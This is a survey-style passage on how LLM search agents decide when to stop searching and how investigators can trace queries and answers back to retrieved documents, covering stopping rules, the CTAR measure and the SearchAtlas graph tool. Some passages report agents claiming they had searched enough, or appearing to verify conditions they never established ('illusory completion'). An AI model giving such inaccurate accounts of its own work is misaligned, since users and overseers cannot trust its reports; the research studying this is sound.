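Search-R1 learned to search from rewards for correct answers alone. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, published in May of that year, trained an agent called InForage with rewards based on foraging theory. For a run of $T$ steps the reward is

$$R = \beta^{\max(0,\,T-2)}\,(R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha R_{\text{gain}})$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ scores the final answer. $R_{\text{gain}}$ is the largest share of the known evidence pages that the agent had retrieved at any point, which is the share retrieved by the end because it can't fall during a run. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ penalises long runs. With $\beta = 0.9$, each step beyond the second increases the reward only if it raises the sum in the brackets by more than 11%. This resembles the rule for leaving a patch, except that the threshold comes from a fixed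 penalty and not from what the agent could find elsewhere.

The gain reward requires questions whose evidence pages are known. Annotators started from a factual claim, searched the web, and followed one page to another until they had at least four claims that a question could combine. They produced 500 examples by hand, and GPT-4o then generated 20,000 more. InForage was first trained to imitate search runs that a stronger model had written from such material, and then trained by reinforcement learning with the rewards.

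InForage gave exactly the right answer 41.0% of the time, averaged over eight sets of questions, against 35.6% for the better of two versions of Search-R1 built on the same small model. The margin was largest on Qian and Liu's own web questions, at 44.1% against 29.2%, but InForage had trained on questions of that kind. Removing only the gain reward is a fairer test of the foraging idea, and it consistently lowered accuracy. Removing the length penalty also lowered accuracy, except on the web questions, which may need longer searches.

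So rewarding an agent for finding evidence helps it answer questions. But Qian and Liu report only accuracy, which doesn't show whether the trained agent chooses queries by following cues in its results. Pirolli and Card also use "scent" to mean a property of the cues a searcher sees, whereas Qian and Liu locate it in the model's own reasoning and queries. The gain reward also rewards the model for retrieving a page whether or not the model then uses it. The paper doesn't contradict the findings of Pezzuti and colleagues, who didn't study any agent trained in this way.

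A foraging trail may prove little about whether earlier results shaped later queries, as one run printed by Qian and Liu shows. The agent has to identify a tennis player with more than ten major titles who did well at a recent top tournament in Florida and reached a ranking milestone. Its first search returns Novak Djokovic and Rafael Nadal, among others, and its second identifies the Miami Open as the Florida tournament. It then searches for which of these players has recently won matches there. The agent seems to have built this third query from the two earlier results, but a language model could easily know both the players and the tournament from training.

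Qian and Liu took their web questions from pages published in early 2025 to keep the model from answering from memory. This seems to have worked for the answers, since the original model got only 4% of them right without searching, but the model may still have known the names that came up along the way. The fourth query is better evidence that a search result shaped the next search, because it is about Djokovic alone and comes just after a result about his recent match wins in Miami. Without that result, the agent would have had less reason to drop Nadal.

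## Reading the decision to stop

When an agent reads three documents and answers straight after the third, whether the third settled the question depends on the agent's stopping rule, the condition under which it ends the search and answers. Logs rarely include this rule, and the last document can play very different roles under rules that produce the same log.

### Stopping at something good enough

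In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon argued that people with limited capacity to process information may settle for a choice that is good enough, which is now called satisficing. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) describes this as an algorithm in which the searcher stops at the first satisfactory option. Simon also allowed for a cap on the number of options, so a search can end for the time being without a satisfactory one.

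Unless the cap ended the search, the last item in a satisficer's log is the one it chose, and every earlier item fell short of its threshold. In this case, the last item does deserve the credit for the answer.

Shopping agents sometimes behave much like this. In the hardest tasks of *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of agents in online shops designed to steer them, the best product was deep in the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 of these episodes, and in all 50 it stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought something that met the requirements but wasn't the best. Agents often wrote that they had searched enough, in both successful and failed episodes, so such a remark is poor evidence that they had.

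Questions like the one about Hawaii don't fit satisficing so well, because no single document has to contain a satisfactory answer. The agent may need to combine information from several.

### Stopping at a threshold of evidence

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald and other mathematicians developed sequential analysis to help with military and industrial decisions, as *Knowing When To Stop* (2009) recounts. Analysts using this method weigh each observation as it arrives and stop once the evidence is strong enough, instead of fixing the number of observations beforehand.

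Suppose an agent has a candidate answer, and let $H$ mean that the candidate is right. If the agent starts with odds $O_0$ on $H$ and reads documents $d_1, \dots, d_n$, its odds become

$$O_n = O_0 \prod_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{P(d_i \mid H)}{P(d_i \mid \bar{H})}$$

The agent accepts the candidate when $O_n \ge A$, rejects it when $O_n \le B$, and otherwise reads another document. Wald derived the two thresholds from tolerable error rates. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of accepting a wrong candidate and $\beta$ the chance of rejecting a right one. If the odds start even, $A \approx (1-\beta)/\alpha$ and $B \approx \beta/(1-\alpha)$. With both error rates at 5%, $A$ is about 19.

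So take an agent that starts at even odds, stops at 19 to 1, and reads documents with likelihood ratios of 4, 1 and 5. Its odds go to 4, stay at 4, then rise to 20, and it stops. The third document triggered the stop, but it didn't do all the work. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so they give each document a share:

$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 20} \approx 46\%, \qquad \frac{\ln 1}{\ln 20} = 0, \qquad \frac{\ln 5}{\ln 20} \approx 54\%$$

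If the agent reads the same documents in reverse, its odds go to 5, 5 and then 20. The document with a ratio of 4 now triggers the stop, but every share is the same as before. If the two useful documents had come first, the agent would have stopped without opening the empty one.

Each document's share of the credit stays the same when the documents are reordered only because its likelihood ratio doesn't depend on what the agent has already read. If the third document merely copied the first, whichever of the two the agent read later would have a ratio near 1, and the credit would depend on the order.

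A cap of three searches would leave the same log as a fixed threshold. The agent would then have answered after the third document even if that document's ratio had been 1 and the odds had stayed at 4. If we know that the agent uses a fixed threshold, we can infer that the third document moved the odds past it, but under a cap we can't even infer that the document was relevant.

The threshold may not be fixed, either. Hausmann and Läge's *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making* (2008) models people's threshold as a personal "desired level of confidence". Experiments have also found that people's thresholds can change during a search. If the threshold falls during an agent's run, a document too weak to trigger a stop early on can trigger one later.

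### Stopping when nothing left is worth the cost

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, considers a searcher with several sources, each holding an unknown reward. Finding out what a source holds costs a fee, and at the end the searcher keeps the best reward found. For a source with search cost $c_i$ and reward distribution $F_i$, the reservation value $z_i$ is the solution to

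$$c_i = \int_{z_i}^{\infty} (x - z_i)\, dF_i(x)$$

The right side is the expected improvement from searching the source when the searcher already holds $z_i$, which is the point where searching is exactly worth its cost. (Weitzman's full version also discounts rewards that take time to obtain.) The best strategy is to search the source with the highest reservation value next, and to stop when the best reward found so far is above the reservation value of every source left.

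Here is an invented example in which each search costs 1.

| Source | Reward | Expected reward | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 or 5, equally likely | 7.5 | 8 |
| B | 9 or 0, equally likely | 4.5 | 7 |
| C | 5.5 for certain | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The searcher tries A first and finds 5. That is less than B's reservation value of 7, so the searcher tries B next and finds nothing. Searching C isn't worthwhile for someone who already has 5, so the searcher stops and keeps the 5 from A. The search ends after B, an empty source, only because B was the last one worth trying.

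C also has a higher expected reward than B, but the searcher prefers B for its chance of a 9. So if an agent passes over the source that looks better on average, an investigator can't conclude that the agent misjudged it.

Weitzman assumes that the sources are independent, an assumption that search agents routinely violate. The Hawaii agent could not search for Linda Lingle's party until it had read the passage naming her. A bridge document like this one changes the value of the remaining searches, so an investigator would have to recalculate the reservation values after every step.

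### Rules that people use

Browne and Pitts, who study how people gather information for decisions, use a list of less mathematical stopping rules. The last column of the table gives the most likely role of the last document under each rule.

| Rule | The person stops when | The last document probably |
|---|---|---|
| Mental list | every item on a list drawn up beforehand has information | filled the last gap |
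| Single criterion | the one thing that matters has an answer | supplied that answer |
| Magnitude threshold | the total amount of information seems enough | brought the total up to the mark |
| Difference threshold | new information adds too little | was nearly redundant |
| Representational stability | their picture of the situation no longer changes | changed nothing |

The last two rules reverse the usual inference, because an agent following them stops when a document turns out not to matter. The foraging rule for leaving a patch has the same effect.

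### What ends an agent's run

An agent may stop because it reaches a limit set by its software, such as the four searches allowed in the Hawaii example. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy tasks, allows 150 actions. Of 1,053 runs that left required work undone, 219 reached this limit, while 744 ended because the agent declared that it had finished. These proportions varied widely by model. All 87 incomplete runs by Gemini 3.7 Flash ended before the limit, whereas the model Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs.

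Some software forces an answer when the agent reaches a limit. The system in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) explores several lines of reasoning at once. If it runs out of searches, or nearly out of tokens, before any line has produced an answer, it takes the unfinished line with the highest estimated value and extracts an answer from it. The last document in the log may belong to a different line, in which case the model didn't have it in context when it answered.

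A separate controller can also end the search based on the evidence. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, built one to find out whether agents would stop on that basis by themselves. They gave agents questions from HotpotQA and a search tool that they could make fail by having it return paragraphs belonging to other questions. Each agent could take up to eight actions. After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, and the original agent never saw this exchange.

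Every model whose judgements were recorded called the failing tool's results useless at least 97% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they mostly kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them unprompted. When the controller made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

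To see what does drive the stops, Zhang and colleagues compare decisions at the same step of different runs:

$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results judged useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest judged useless, an earlier one useful})$$

Holding the step fixed matters because a run of useless results gets longer as the search goes on, so an agent that stops late would otherwise seem to be responding to the results. $\Delta$ is zero for an agent that stops based on the step number alone and positive for one that stops after enough useless results. For the four open models, $\Delta$ was between −0.11 and −0.02 when they acted alone and between 0.33 and 0.37 with the controller, which forced them to answer after five useless results in a row.

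Telling agents about their budget changed when they stopped. When the tool was failing and the prompt stated the limit and showed a counter, the three smaller models gave 51–79% of their answers on the last possible action. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and roughly doubled their searches, without improving accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 performed best, and its stops partly followed the evidence, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the controller would have intervened.

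These results don't rule out a threshold of useful evidence. Under Wald's rule, a useless document has a ratio of 1 and should trigger nothing, and we'd expect a negative $\Delta$ if agents tend to answer once they have found something useful. The experiment does undermine the idea that an agent that answers after a long search must have concluded there was nothing more to find, since it may just have reached the deadline. The failures were artificial, though, and most of the controls ran on small open models.

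### Learning when to stop

Developers can also train the decision into the model. Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, score what each search $l$ brings back, $e_l$, by its utility:

$$U(e_l) = \rho \cdot \text{Novelty}(e_l) + (1-\rho) \cdot \text{Effectiveness}(e_l)$$

Novelty is high when the retrieved passages differ from those of earlier searches. Effectiveness measures how far the text added to the context raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer, and the constant $\rho$ sets the balance between them. During training a controller tells the agent to stop at the first search where

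$$\max\big(U(e_{l-m+1}), \dots, U(e_l)\big) < \delta_{\text{stop}}$$

that is, once $m$ searches in a row have all had low utility. It can also send the agent back for one more search, if recent searches were useful and the model still gives the correct answer a low score. The controller intervenes less and less as training goes on, and the finished agent works without it.

The finished agent scored 9.4 percentage points higher on average than Search-R1 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points higher with a 3-billion-parameter model, when Search-R1 was built on the same instruction-tuned model. The gain over a stronger 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 was just under 5 points. The method also teaches the agent which passages to read in full, so stopping accounts for only part of the gain. Without control over when to continue or stop, the 3-billion-parameter agent's average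 fell from 41.1% to 38.0%.

Xiong and colleagues also tested the stopping point directly:

| Questions | As trained | One more search forced | Last search removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 53.3% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| HotpotQA | 40.2% | 38.1% | 29.4% |

Removing the last search did much more harm than adding one, so for this agent the last search often supplied something the answer needed. But the agent averaged only 1.6 searches per question on Natural Questions and 2.4 on HotpotQA, so the last search must often have been the only one. The result may not carry over to an agent that makes fifty searches per question.

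*A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026) describes search as a series of choices between two actions. The agent can "select" the next document from an existing ranked list or "spawn" a new list, for instance by writing a new query. Neither action ends the search. A judging budget $J$ sets the end, because documents count towards the score only up to step $J$. In the main experiment, $J$ equals the number of relevant documents known to exist, which an agent in real use could not know.

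In a further experiment, a run stops after 20, 30 or 50 newly judged documents in a row are irrelevant, and a single relevant one resets the count. A run that ends this way therefore always ends with at least 20 irrelevant documents. The stopping point also depends on the order of reading. A policy that switched between lists ran longer than one that worked down a single list, because it kept finding new relevant documents that reset the count. Huo and colleagues leave learned stopping decisions to future work.

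### Stopping with requirements unchecked

An agent that followed the mental-list rule would stop only after checking every condition in the question. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, tested whether agents do this. They took 215 questions, each with at least three separate conditions on the answer, from five benchmarks. A language model then went through each run step by step and kept a ledger. For every candidate answer and condition, the ledger recorded whether the search results showed that the candidate met the condition, refuted this or left it unknown, and whether the agent affirmed it, denied it or never addressed it in its reasoning.

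Ko and colleagues count a final answer as underverified if the search results did not establish every condition for it. They call the agent's mistaken belief that it has finished "illusory completion".

| Agent | Correct answers | Underverified answers |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 13.0% | 93.5% |
| WebExplorer | 36.3% | 72.6% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% |

Even the most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, stopped with something unestablished on more than half of the 215 questions. It still answered more than a third of those correctly, or 19.1% of all the questions.

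The ledger distinguishes four ways this happens, and one run can show several. An agent may assert without evidence that a condition holds, overlook evidence against it, repeat searches that bring nothing new, or stop without addressing the condition. The last of these, premature exit, occurred in 33% of Tongyi DeepResearch's runs.

For one question, the agent had to name the rabbi who had served both Congregation Keneseth Israel in Philadelphia and Congregation Beth Israel in West Hartford. Its first searches showed that Stephen Fuchs had led Beth Israel. It then searched for his name together with Keneseth Israel several times, in slightly different words. The results mentioned Fuchs and Keneseth Israel close together, in one case because Fuchs had officiated at a wedding, and the agent answered "Rabbi Stephen Lewis Fuchs". The correct answer was Abraham Feldman. The later searches had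 added almost no evidence, although in the log the agent appears to have checked carefully until it had confirmation.

Showing agents the state of the ledger as they worked improved their results. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, a simple agent's underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8%, and its accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. Making the same agent reconsider up to three times before answering cut underverified answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy only to 41.3%.

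The accuracy of the percentages depends on the model that kept the ledger. Human annotators agreed with that model 93% of the time, but they checked only 30 questions, all from runs with fewer than six searches or page visits. "Underverified" also refers only to support in the retrieved text. An agent that skips a condition may have learned in training that it was met, which would explain some of the correct answers.

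SeekBench, a test introduced in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, examines the individual steps taken by search agents trained by reinforcement learning. According to *DoGBench* (2026), these agents answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of evaluated runs.

### Before crediting the last document

The first check is whether the agent could have kept searching. The limit on searches is usually in the software's settings, and the prompt may mention it too. If neither is available, a cluster of runs by the same agent ending at exactly the same step suggests a limit. A controller may also have removed the search tool before the model answered, so it helps to check whether the tool was still available.

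The next checks are whether the last document reached the model and contained anything new, and then where the answer first appears in the agent's reasoning or queries. Fuchs's name was in the agent's queries well before the end, so the last results could at most have confirmed a choice the agent had already made. An answer that first appears after the last document is better evidence that the document shaped it, though a model under a deadline may only then have stated an answer it already had from memory.

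When a question has several conditions, a reader can list them and note which document first supports each one. According to that paper's introduction, the last passage in the Hawaii run supplied the party and the earlier one supplied the name. A condition that no document supports suggests that the agent stopped for some reason other than having complete evidence.

Anyone who can replay the run can raise the limit, tell the agent about the change if the original prompt stated a limit, and let it continue from just before the last search. If the agent keeps searching past the point where it originally answered in most repeats, the old limit probably caused the stop.

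## Tracing the words of a query to earlier results

An investigator who has rebuilt the results of each search can check whether they contain the words of the agent's next query. Researchers did this with human searchers before search agents existed. In *Lessons from the Journey*, Eickhoff, Teevan and colleagues (2014) studied 26.4 million sessions from a search engine's logs for February 2013. In one session, somebody searched for "How to expand wifi range", clicked on a page at repeaterstore.com, and then searched for "Wifi repeater how to". The word "repeater" was new, and the searcher may well have learned it from that page.

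Across the logs, about a quarter of the words people added to their queries had appeared in the snippets on the previous results page. Pages they had just visited for at least 30 seconds contained 41–45% of the added words, and pages visited more briefly contained 10–13%. These figures overlap because a word can appear in several places, and about half of the added words appeared in none of them. The gap between long and short visits suggests that people pick up words by reading, although it would also arise if there were more long visits or if those pages had more text.

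### Scoring a query

Agents leave no clicks or reading times, so Ning and colleagues compare each query with everything the search service could have returned. They call their measure the Context-driven Term Adoption Rate (CTAR). Let $T(x)$ be the set of different words in a text $x$, in lower case and without stopwords such as "the" and "of". The new terms in a query are those missing from the query just before it:

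$$N_{k+1} = T(q_{k+1}) \setminus T(q_k)$$

CTAR is the share of these new terms that occur in earlier results:

$$\text{CTAR}_k = \frac{|N_{k+1} \cap C_k|}{|N_{k+1}|}$$

$C_k$ can be the words in only the last set of results or in all results since the session began. If a query has no new terms, Ning and colleagues set its score to zero.

In the Hawaii run, with invented wording for the queries, the agent first searches for "6th governor of Hawaii" and receives the passage naming Linda Lingle. It then searches for "Linda Lingle political party". All four words are new, but only "Linda" and "Lingle" occur in the passage, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

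This makes the agent look half guided by its evidence, even though "political party" was in the user's question. The score also changes for reasons unrelated to how the agent used the passage. If the agent had included "political party" in its first query, only "Linda" and "Lingle" would be new and the score would be 1. It would also be 1 if another passage in the results mentioned a political party.

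Removing the question's words before scoring solves this, giving 2/2 in all three cases. Ning and colleagues couldn't do this because a search service never receives the user's question. Removing the words can also hide a document's influence, since a document may be the reason an agent goes back to part of the question.

Words from older queries need the same treatment. Suppose the agent searches for "Hawaii governor global warming", then "Linda Lingle", then "Linda Lingle global warming". CTAR counts "global" and "warming" as new in the third query because they are missing from the second. Both words probably occur in the results of the first query, because that query contained them. The version of CTAR that uses all earlier results would therefore trace them to evidence, although the agent wrote them before it had any. This may happen often, because the agents studied by Pezzuti and colleagues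 frequently returned to older queries.

### Four types of reformulation

Ning and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to sort about 339,000 pairs of neighbouring queries into four types, and calculated the average CTAR for each type. The pairs came from sessions of two to ten queries. On a sample of 2,000 pairs, a second language model chose the same type 95% of the time. The examples in the table are from the logs.

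| Type | What the next query does | Example | Share of pairs | CTAR, all earlier results | CTAR, last results only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | Adds constraints | "Recent climate data Durban" → "Average temperature in Durban 2025" | 21.76% | 78.35% | 70.93% |
| Exploration | Moves to another aspect of the topic | "Headquarters of Oberoi Hotels" → "Parent company of Oberoi Hotels" | 37.07% | 69.59% | 60.14% |
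| Generalisation | Removes constraints | "Key events that ended Hitler's dictatorship" → "Hitler's dictatorship" | 9.02% | 52.95% | 49.44% |
| Repetition | Asks for the same thing again | "Handi-Snacks parent company" → "Who owns Handi-Snacks" | 32.15% | 20.92% | 19.77% |
| All pairs | | | 100% | 54.35% | 48.54% |

The 54.35% in the bottom row is an average of the scores for individual pairs, as readers can confirm by weighting the four types by their shares. It is not the percentage of all new words that come from earlier results. For example, if one query adds a single word that can be traced to the results and another adds nine words that can't, their average score is 50%, although only one new word in ten is traceable.

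Most of the traceable words occur in the latest results. Ning and colleagues also scored queries against results from two, three and more steps back, and found weaker but still substantial matches. Agents may have taken words from these older results, but successive searches may also return some of the same documents, so Ning and colleagues don't treat the older matches as proof that they did.

### Why repetition scores so low

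Repetition has by far the lowest score, partly because of the scoring rule. A query that repeats the previous one word for word has no new terms, so it scores zero whatever the agent did with the evidence. The low score alone therefore doesn't show that agents repeat themselves when they are ignoring their results.

The published figures don't show how many repetitions add no new words, but the effect could be large. If 70% added none, the other 30% would have to average about 70% to produce the reported score of 20.92%, and exploration has that same score. Repeated queries have an average Jaccard similarity of 82%, so many of them probably add no new words. Leaving out repetition raises the overall average from 54% to about 70%.

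The rule also lowers the figure for generalisation. In the example from the table, the agent shortens its query to "Hitler's dictatorship", which contains no new words, so it scores zero. A better rule would leave such pairs out of the average and report their number separately.

Repetition becomes more common as some sessions go on, which complicates tracking CTAR through a run. In fact-seeking sessions (89% of those labelled), repetition accounted for 34% of reformulations overall but 42.68% by step 9. A fall in CTAR late in a run may therefore only mean that the agent has stopped adding words. Ning and colleagues suggest that repetition could indicate a stalled search, but they also mention verification and restrictions in the client's software as possible causes. The increase may also reflect which sessions last longest, since short ones never reach step 9.

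Agents that repeat a query mostly get the same documents back. The two sets of results have an average Jaccard similarity of 78%, compared with 7% after exploration. Agents could request more documents, up to 100 per query, but only 1.35% of sessions ever vary the number.

### Missed paraphrases and lucky matches

CTAR requires an exact match. In the Handi-Snacks example, the new query contains "owns", so a page saying that a company "owned" the brand wouldn't count. Ning and colleagues prefer exact matching because it is easy to interpret and needs no threshold for how similar two words must be. They describe CTAR as conservative, since a measure that recognised paraphrases would usually give higher scores.

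The score underestimates the influence of earlier results when the agent paraphrases them, but coincidental matches raise it. For example, when the agent looking for climate data on Durban searches for the average temperature, almost any page of climate data would contain the words "average" and "temperature". The agent could have planned this query and the previous one before seeing any results, and the score would still be high.

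Longer results make such coincidences more likely. Fact-seeking sessions requested an average of 8 documents per query, while sessions looking for instructions requested 37, which gave a word more chances to match. CTAR doesn't adjust for this. The set of all earlier results includes the last results, so the score against the full set can never be lower than the score against the last results alone. Some of the 5.81-point gap between the two scores would come from the extra text even if agents used only the last results.

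One way to estimate the effect of coincidence is to score each query against results from unrelated sessions. The analyst would pick other sessions at random, matching them on the document collection, the number of documents per query and the number of earlier searches. For a single query, the expected score is

$$b_k = \frac{1}{|N_{k+1}|}\sum_{w \in N_{k+1}} P(w \in C')$$

where $C'$ is the set of words in the unrelated results. Suppose "party" occurs in 30% of such result sets, "political" in 24%, "Linda" in 2% and "Lingle" in none. The baseline for "Linda Lingle political party" is then 14%, compared with its actual score of 50%.

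Ning and colleagues report no chance baseline for CTAR, so the 54% figure is hard to interpret. If unrelated results scored 45%, chance could account for most of the matches, but if they scored 10%, most would need another explanation. The scores do fall when the results come from further back in the session. Common words alone wouldn't cause this decline, since they'd match results of any age about equally well, but a gradual change of topic could.

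Comparing against unrelated sessions is also a fairly weak test, because a query will share words with the results of another query on the same topic whether or not the agent reads those results. The logs may contain a better comparison, because some agents send a second query before the service could have answered the first. In those sessions, the analyst could score the second query against the results of the first. The results could not have influenced that query, so the score would reflect only the shared topic and whatever the model recalled from training.

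If it came close to the 48.54% for last results, most of the apparent adoption would not come from reading. The comparison would need to be within each type of reformulation, because agents that send queries together probably spread them over different aspects of the topic.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do have a comparison group, though they work in the opposite direction, measuring how often names in the shown passages appear in the next query. Names that help to distinguish relevant passages appear there 6.1% of the time, while names found only in irrelevant passages appear 1.5% of the time.

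### Words from the conversation

A long conversation between a user and an agent is another large source of query words. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek. The participants requested their chat histories under European data protection law, then donated them. These records include the user's messages and the agent's answers.

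Amani and colleagues trace new query terms to the user's latest message, the earlier conversation, previous search results or the model's own knowledge. In the first round of searching, 30% of the terms trace to the latest message and 80% to the conversation history. These add up to more than 100%, so some terms must count towards both.

In later rounds, search results contribute only marginally to the wording of queries on ChatGPT and Claude, where the conversation remains the main source, and noticeably more on Grok. Their contribution is marginal on Claude even though, in these records, Claude sends one query at a time and so already has the earlier results whenever it writes another. The paper's main text emphasizes search results more, saying that queries increasingly incorporate them as the search goes on. Both descriptions can be right, since the contribution must be zero in the first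 round and could grow while remaining small.

The analysis leaves out DeepSeek because its records don't show the queries, although elsewhere the paper counts 4,092 DeepSeek queries. The other platforms are unevenly represented, with 42,273 searching turns from ChatGPT and only 1,696 from Claude.

These results seem to conflict with those from DeepResearchGym, where on average more than half of the new terms in a query could be traced to earlier results. The agents and tasks were different, but the two methods also treat overlapping words differently. If a word in a query, such as "party", occurs in both the user's question and an earlier result, Amani and colleagues can match it to the conversation, while Ning and colleagues can match it only to the result because they don't have the question.

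However, their approach can hide the influence of search results. Suppose a user asks who the 6th governor of Hawaii was, and the agent searches and answers "Linda Lingle". The user then asks which party she belonged to, and the agent searches for "Linda Lingle party". Her name is now in the conversation history, so an analyst who traces each word only to its nearest source would conclude that search results did not influence the second query. That conclusion would be wrong if the name came from the first search.

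Amani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't perfectly separate retrieved evidence from the model's own knowledge or its unrecorded reasoning. This is hardest for the terms an investigator cares about most, such as the name of a well-known person who also appears in the results.

### Tracing one query by hand

For a single run, the individual words matter more than the averages. An investigator can score the query twice, first counting every new term that occurs in the results, then counting only those absent from the question, the conversation and all earlier queries. Suppose one of the other passages in the Hawaii run mentions a political party. The first method then traces all four words of "Linda Lingle political party" to the results, and the second traces two. The words that only the first method traces have more than one possible source in the log.

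Among the remaining words, rare ones are better evidence than common ones because they are less likely to match by chance, but the model may still have learned a rare name in training. Errors and arbitrary details are more useful. If a snippet misspells Lingle's name as "Lingel" and the agent's next query repeats the misspelling, prior knowledge is unlikely to explain it. The same is true if the query includes a catalogue number that had appeared in one result and nowhere else in the run.

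## Building a graph from search results to the answer

Matching words can link a query to earlier search results, but it doesn't link the answer to them. It also misses cases where a search failed and the agent changed its next query in response. SearchAtlas, a program by Sang and colleagues, turns a whole run into a graph that leads from the user's question through the agent's queries to the answer. An investigator can use the graph to trace a claim in the answer back to the searches behind it.

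### Nodes and edges

Each query is a node, which also holds its results and any pages the agent opened from them. Three more nodes represent the question, the answer and prior knowledge. An edge from one node to another means that something in the first visibly contributed to the second.

| Edge type | From | To | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint use | the question | a query | The query addresses a requirement in the question |
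| Evidence use | a query | a later query or the answer | The later text uses a fact that the earlier query retrieved |
| Failure response | a query | a later query | The later query reacts to a search that visibly failed |
| Prior knowledge | prior knowledge | a query or the answer | The text contains something with no source in the question or earlier results |

Every edge runs forward in time. SearchAtlas never connects two queries that the agent sent in the same turn.

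A search counts as a failure if it returned nothing, if the page was blocked, or if the agent wrote that the results were not good enough. A search doesn't count as a failure just because the agent moved on to the next clue. Failure-response edges record influence that word matching can't detect, since an empty result contains no words to match.

Opened pages don't get their own nodes, so the software assigns each one to a query. It looks for the page's address among the search results from the same turn, then among those from earlier turns. If the address isn't there, it compares the words in the address with the topics of earlier queries, and if that fails, it attributes the page to prior knowledge. When only the topic matches, it records both the query and prior knowledge as sources, because the agent probably made up the address.

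### Choosing the sources of a query

An ordinary program extracts the queries and results and checks which words of each query have appeared before. A language model then takes one query at a time and identifies which earlier searches contributed to it. The model receives the question, the reasoning the agent wrote just before the query, and the earlier queries with their evidence. For every edge it draws from an earlier search to the query, it must cite a sentence of the reasoning or a piece of retrieved text.

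Words that come only from the question need no other source, so "political party" drops out of the query "Linda Lingle political party". Let $U(q)$ be the terms of query $q$ that still need a source, and $S_p$ the terms among them that an earlier search $p$ can explain. SearchAtlas looks for the smallest set of parents $P$ (nodes with an edge to $q$) such that

$$\bigcup_{p \in P} S_p = U(q)$$

The software approximates this by taking the search that explains the most terms, then the one that explains the most of what is left, and so on. The result isn't always the smallest set. Suppose a query has six terms, and one search explains the first three, another the last three, and a third the middle four. The software starts with the search that explains four terms, then needs both of the others to explain the first and last terms, although those two searches would have been enough on their own.

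Keeping the set small makes the graph readable but can hide real influence. If two earlier results contain the same name, the graph will usually show only one as the name's source, even if the agent relied on both.

When two searches explain the same terms, the software picks the more recent one. Sang and colleagues justify this with research on how language models use long contexts. They take this research to show that models rely most on the latest copy of a repeated fact, but they didn't test whether this was true of their five agents.

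The assumption can easily be wrong. Suppose the Hawaii agent had made a third query, "Linda Lingle environmental laws". Her name would be in the results of both earlier searches, so the graph would trace it to the second. But the agent already had the name before the second search, because that query included it. The rule also makes graphs deeper. In this example, it would draw a chain from the first search through the second to the third, when the first search may have supplied the name for both later queries.

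When Sang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the complete logs of 50 runs and asked it to draw the whole graph at once, it found only 3.9% of the edges that people had marked.

### Dividing the answer into factual units

An answer may combine facts from several searches, so SearchAtlas splits it into factual units, such as names, dates and numbers, that a reader could check separately. A language model compares each unit with the text each query retrieved. It counts a paraphrase or a short inference as support, but not a passage that merely covers the same topic.

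A query gets an edge to the answer if its results support at least one unit. If no query's results support a unit, the software draws an edge from prior knowledge to the answer. The software keeps the strongest sources, adds others for any units that still lack support, and removes near-duplicates. It doesn't require the smallest possible set of sources.

If the Hawaii agent had answered "Linda Lingle, the 6th governor, was a Republican", the units would be her name, her office and her party. The first search supports her name and office, and the second supports her party, so the graph would have an edge from each search to the answer.

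Evidence-use edges therefore mean different things in different parts of the graph. An edge between two queries represents a claim that one search supplied material for another. An edge into the answer shows only that the software checked that the retrieved text supports a unit, although Sang and colleagues describe the answer as relying on that text.

### The Lingle run as a graph

In the simple version of the run, the agent searches for "6th governor of Hawaii", then for "Linda Lingle political party", and answers "Republican". The question has an edge to the first query, which is about the 6th governor, and another to the second query, which is about the party. The first query has an edge to the second because the first query's results supplied Lingle's name. The second query has an edge to the answer because its results supplied her party.

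A bridge document appears in the graph as a path from the first query to the answer through the second query, with no direct edge from the first query to the answer.

This graph has no edges for prior knowledge. Even if the model had learned Lingle's name in training, the graph would still attribute the name to any retrieved passage that contains it.

The graph can also miss evidence that influenced a query. In one run, an agent worked out the year 2012 in its reasoning and put it in a query. The researchers settled on an edge from prior knowledge, because the year came from reasoning and not from a search result. But if an agent calculates a year from dates it has read, those dates influenced its query, and an edge from prior knowledge doesn't show that.

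### Comparison with human readers

To test the software, people labelled the graphs for 100 runs, in which five agents each answered the same 20 questions. Two annotators worked on each run, and five of the researchers settled their disagreements. The finished graphs contain 4,109 queries and 7,432 edges.

Sang and colleagues compare the graphs by F1, which combines precision (the share of the software's edges that are in the human graph) with recall (the share of the human edges that the software found). The average F1 was 0.860 with GPT-5.2 as the labelling model and between 0.814 and 0.846 with three other models.

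The overall score overstates how well the software recovers evidence-use edges, which make up 71% of the edges in the human graphs and matter most to an investigator. F1 was 0.769 for these edges and 0.957 for constraint-use edges. The overall score may be higher partly because it requires only that an edge join the right two nodes, so an evidence-use edge that the software labels as a failure response would still count.

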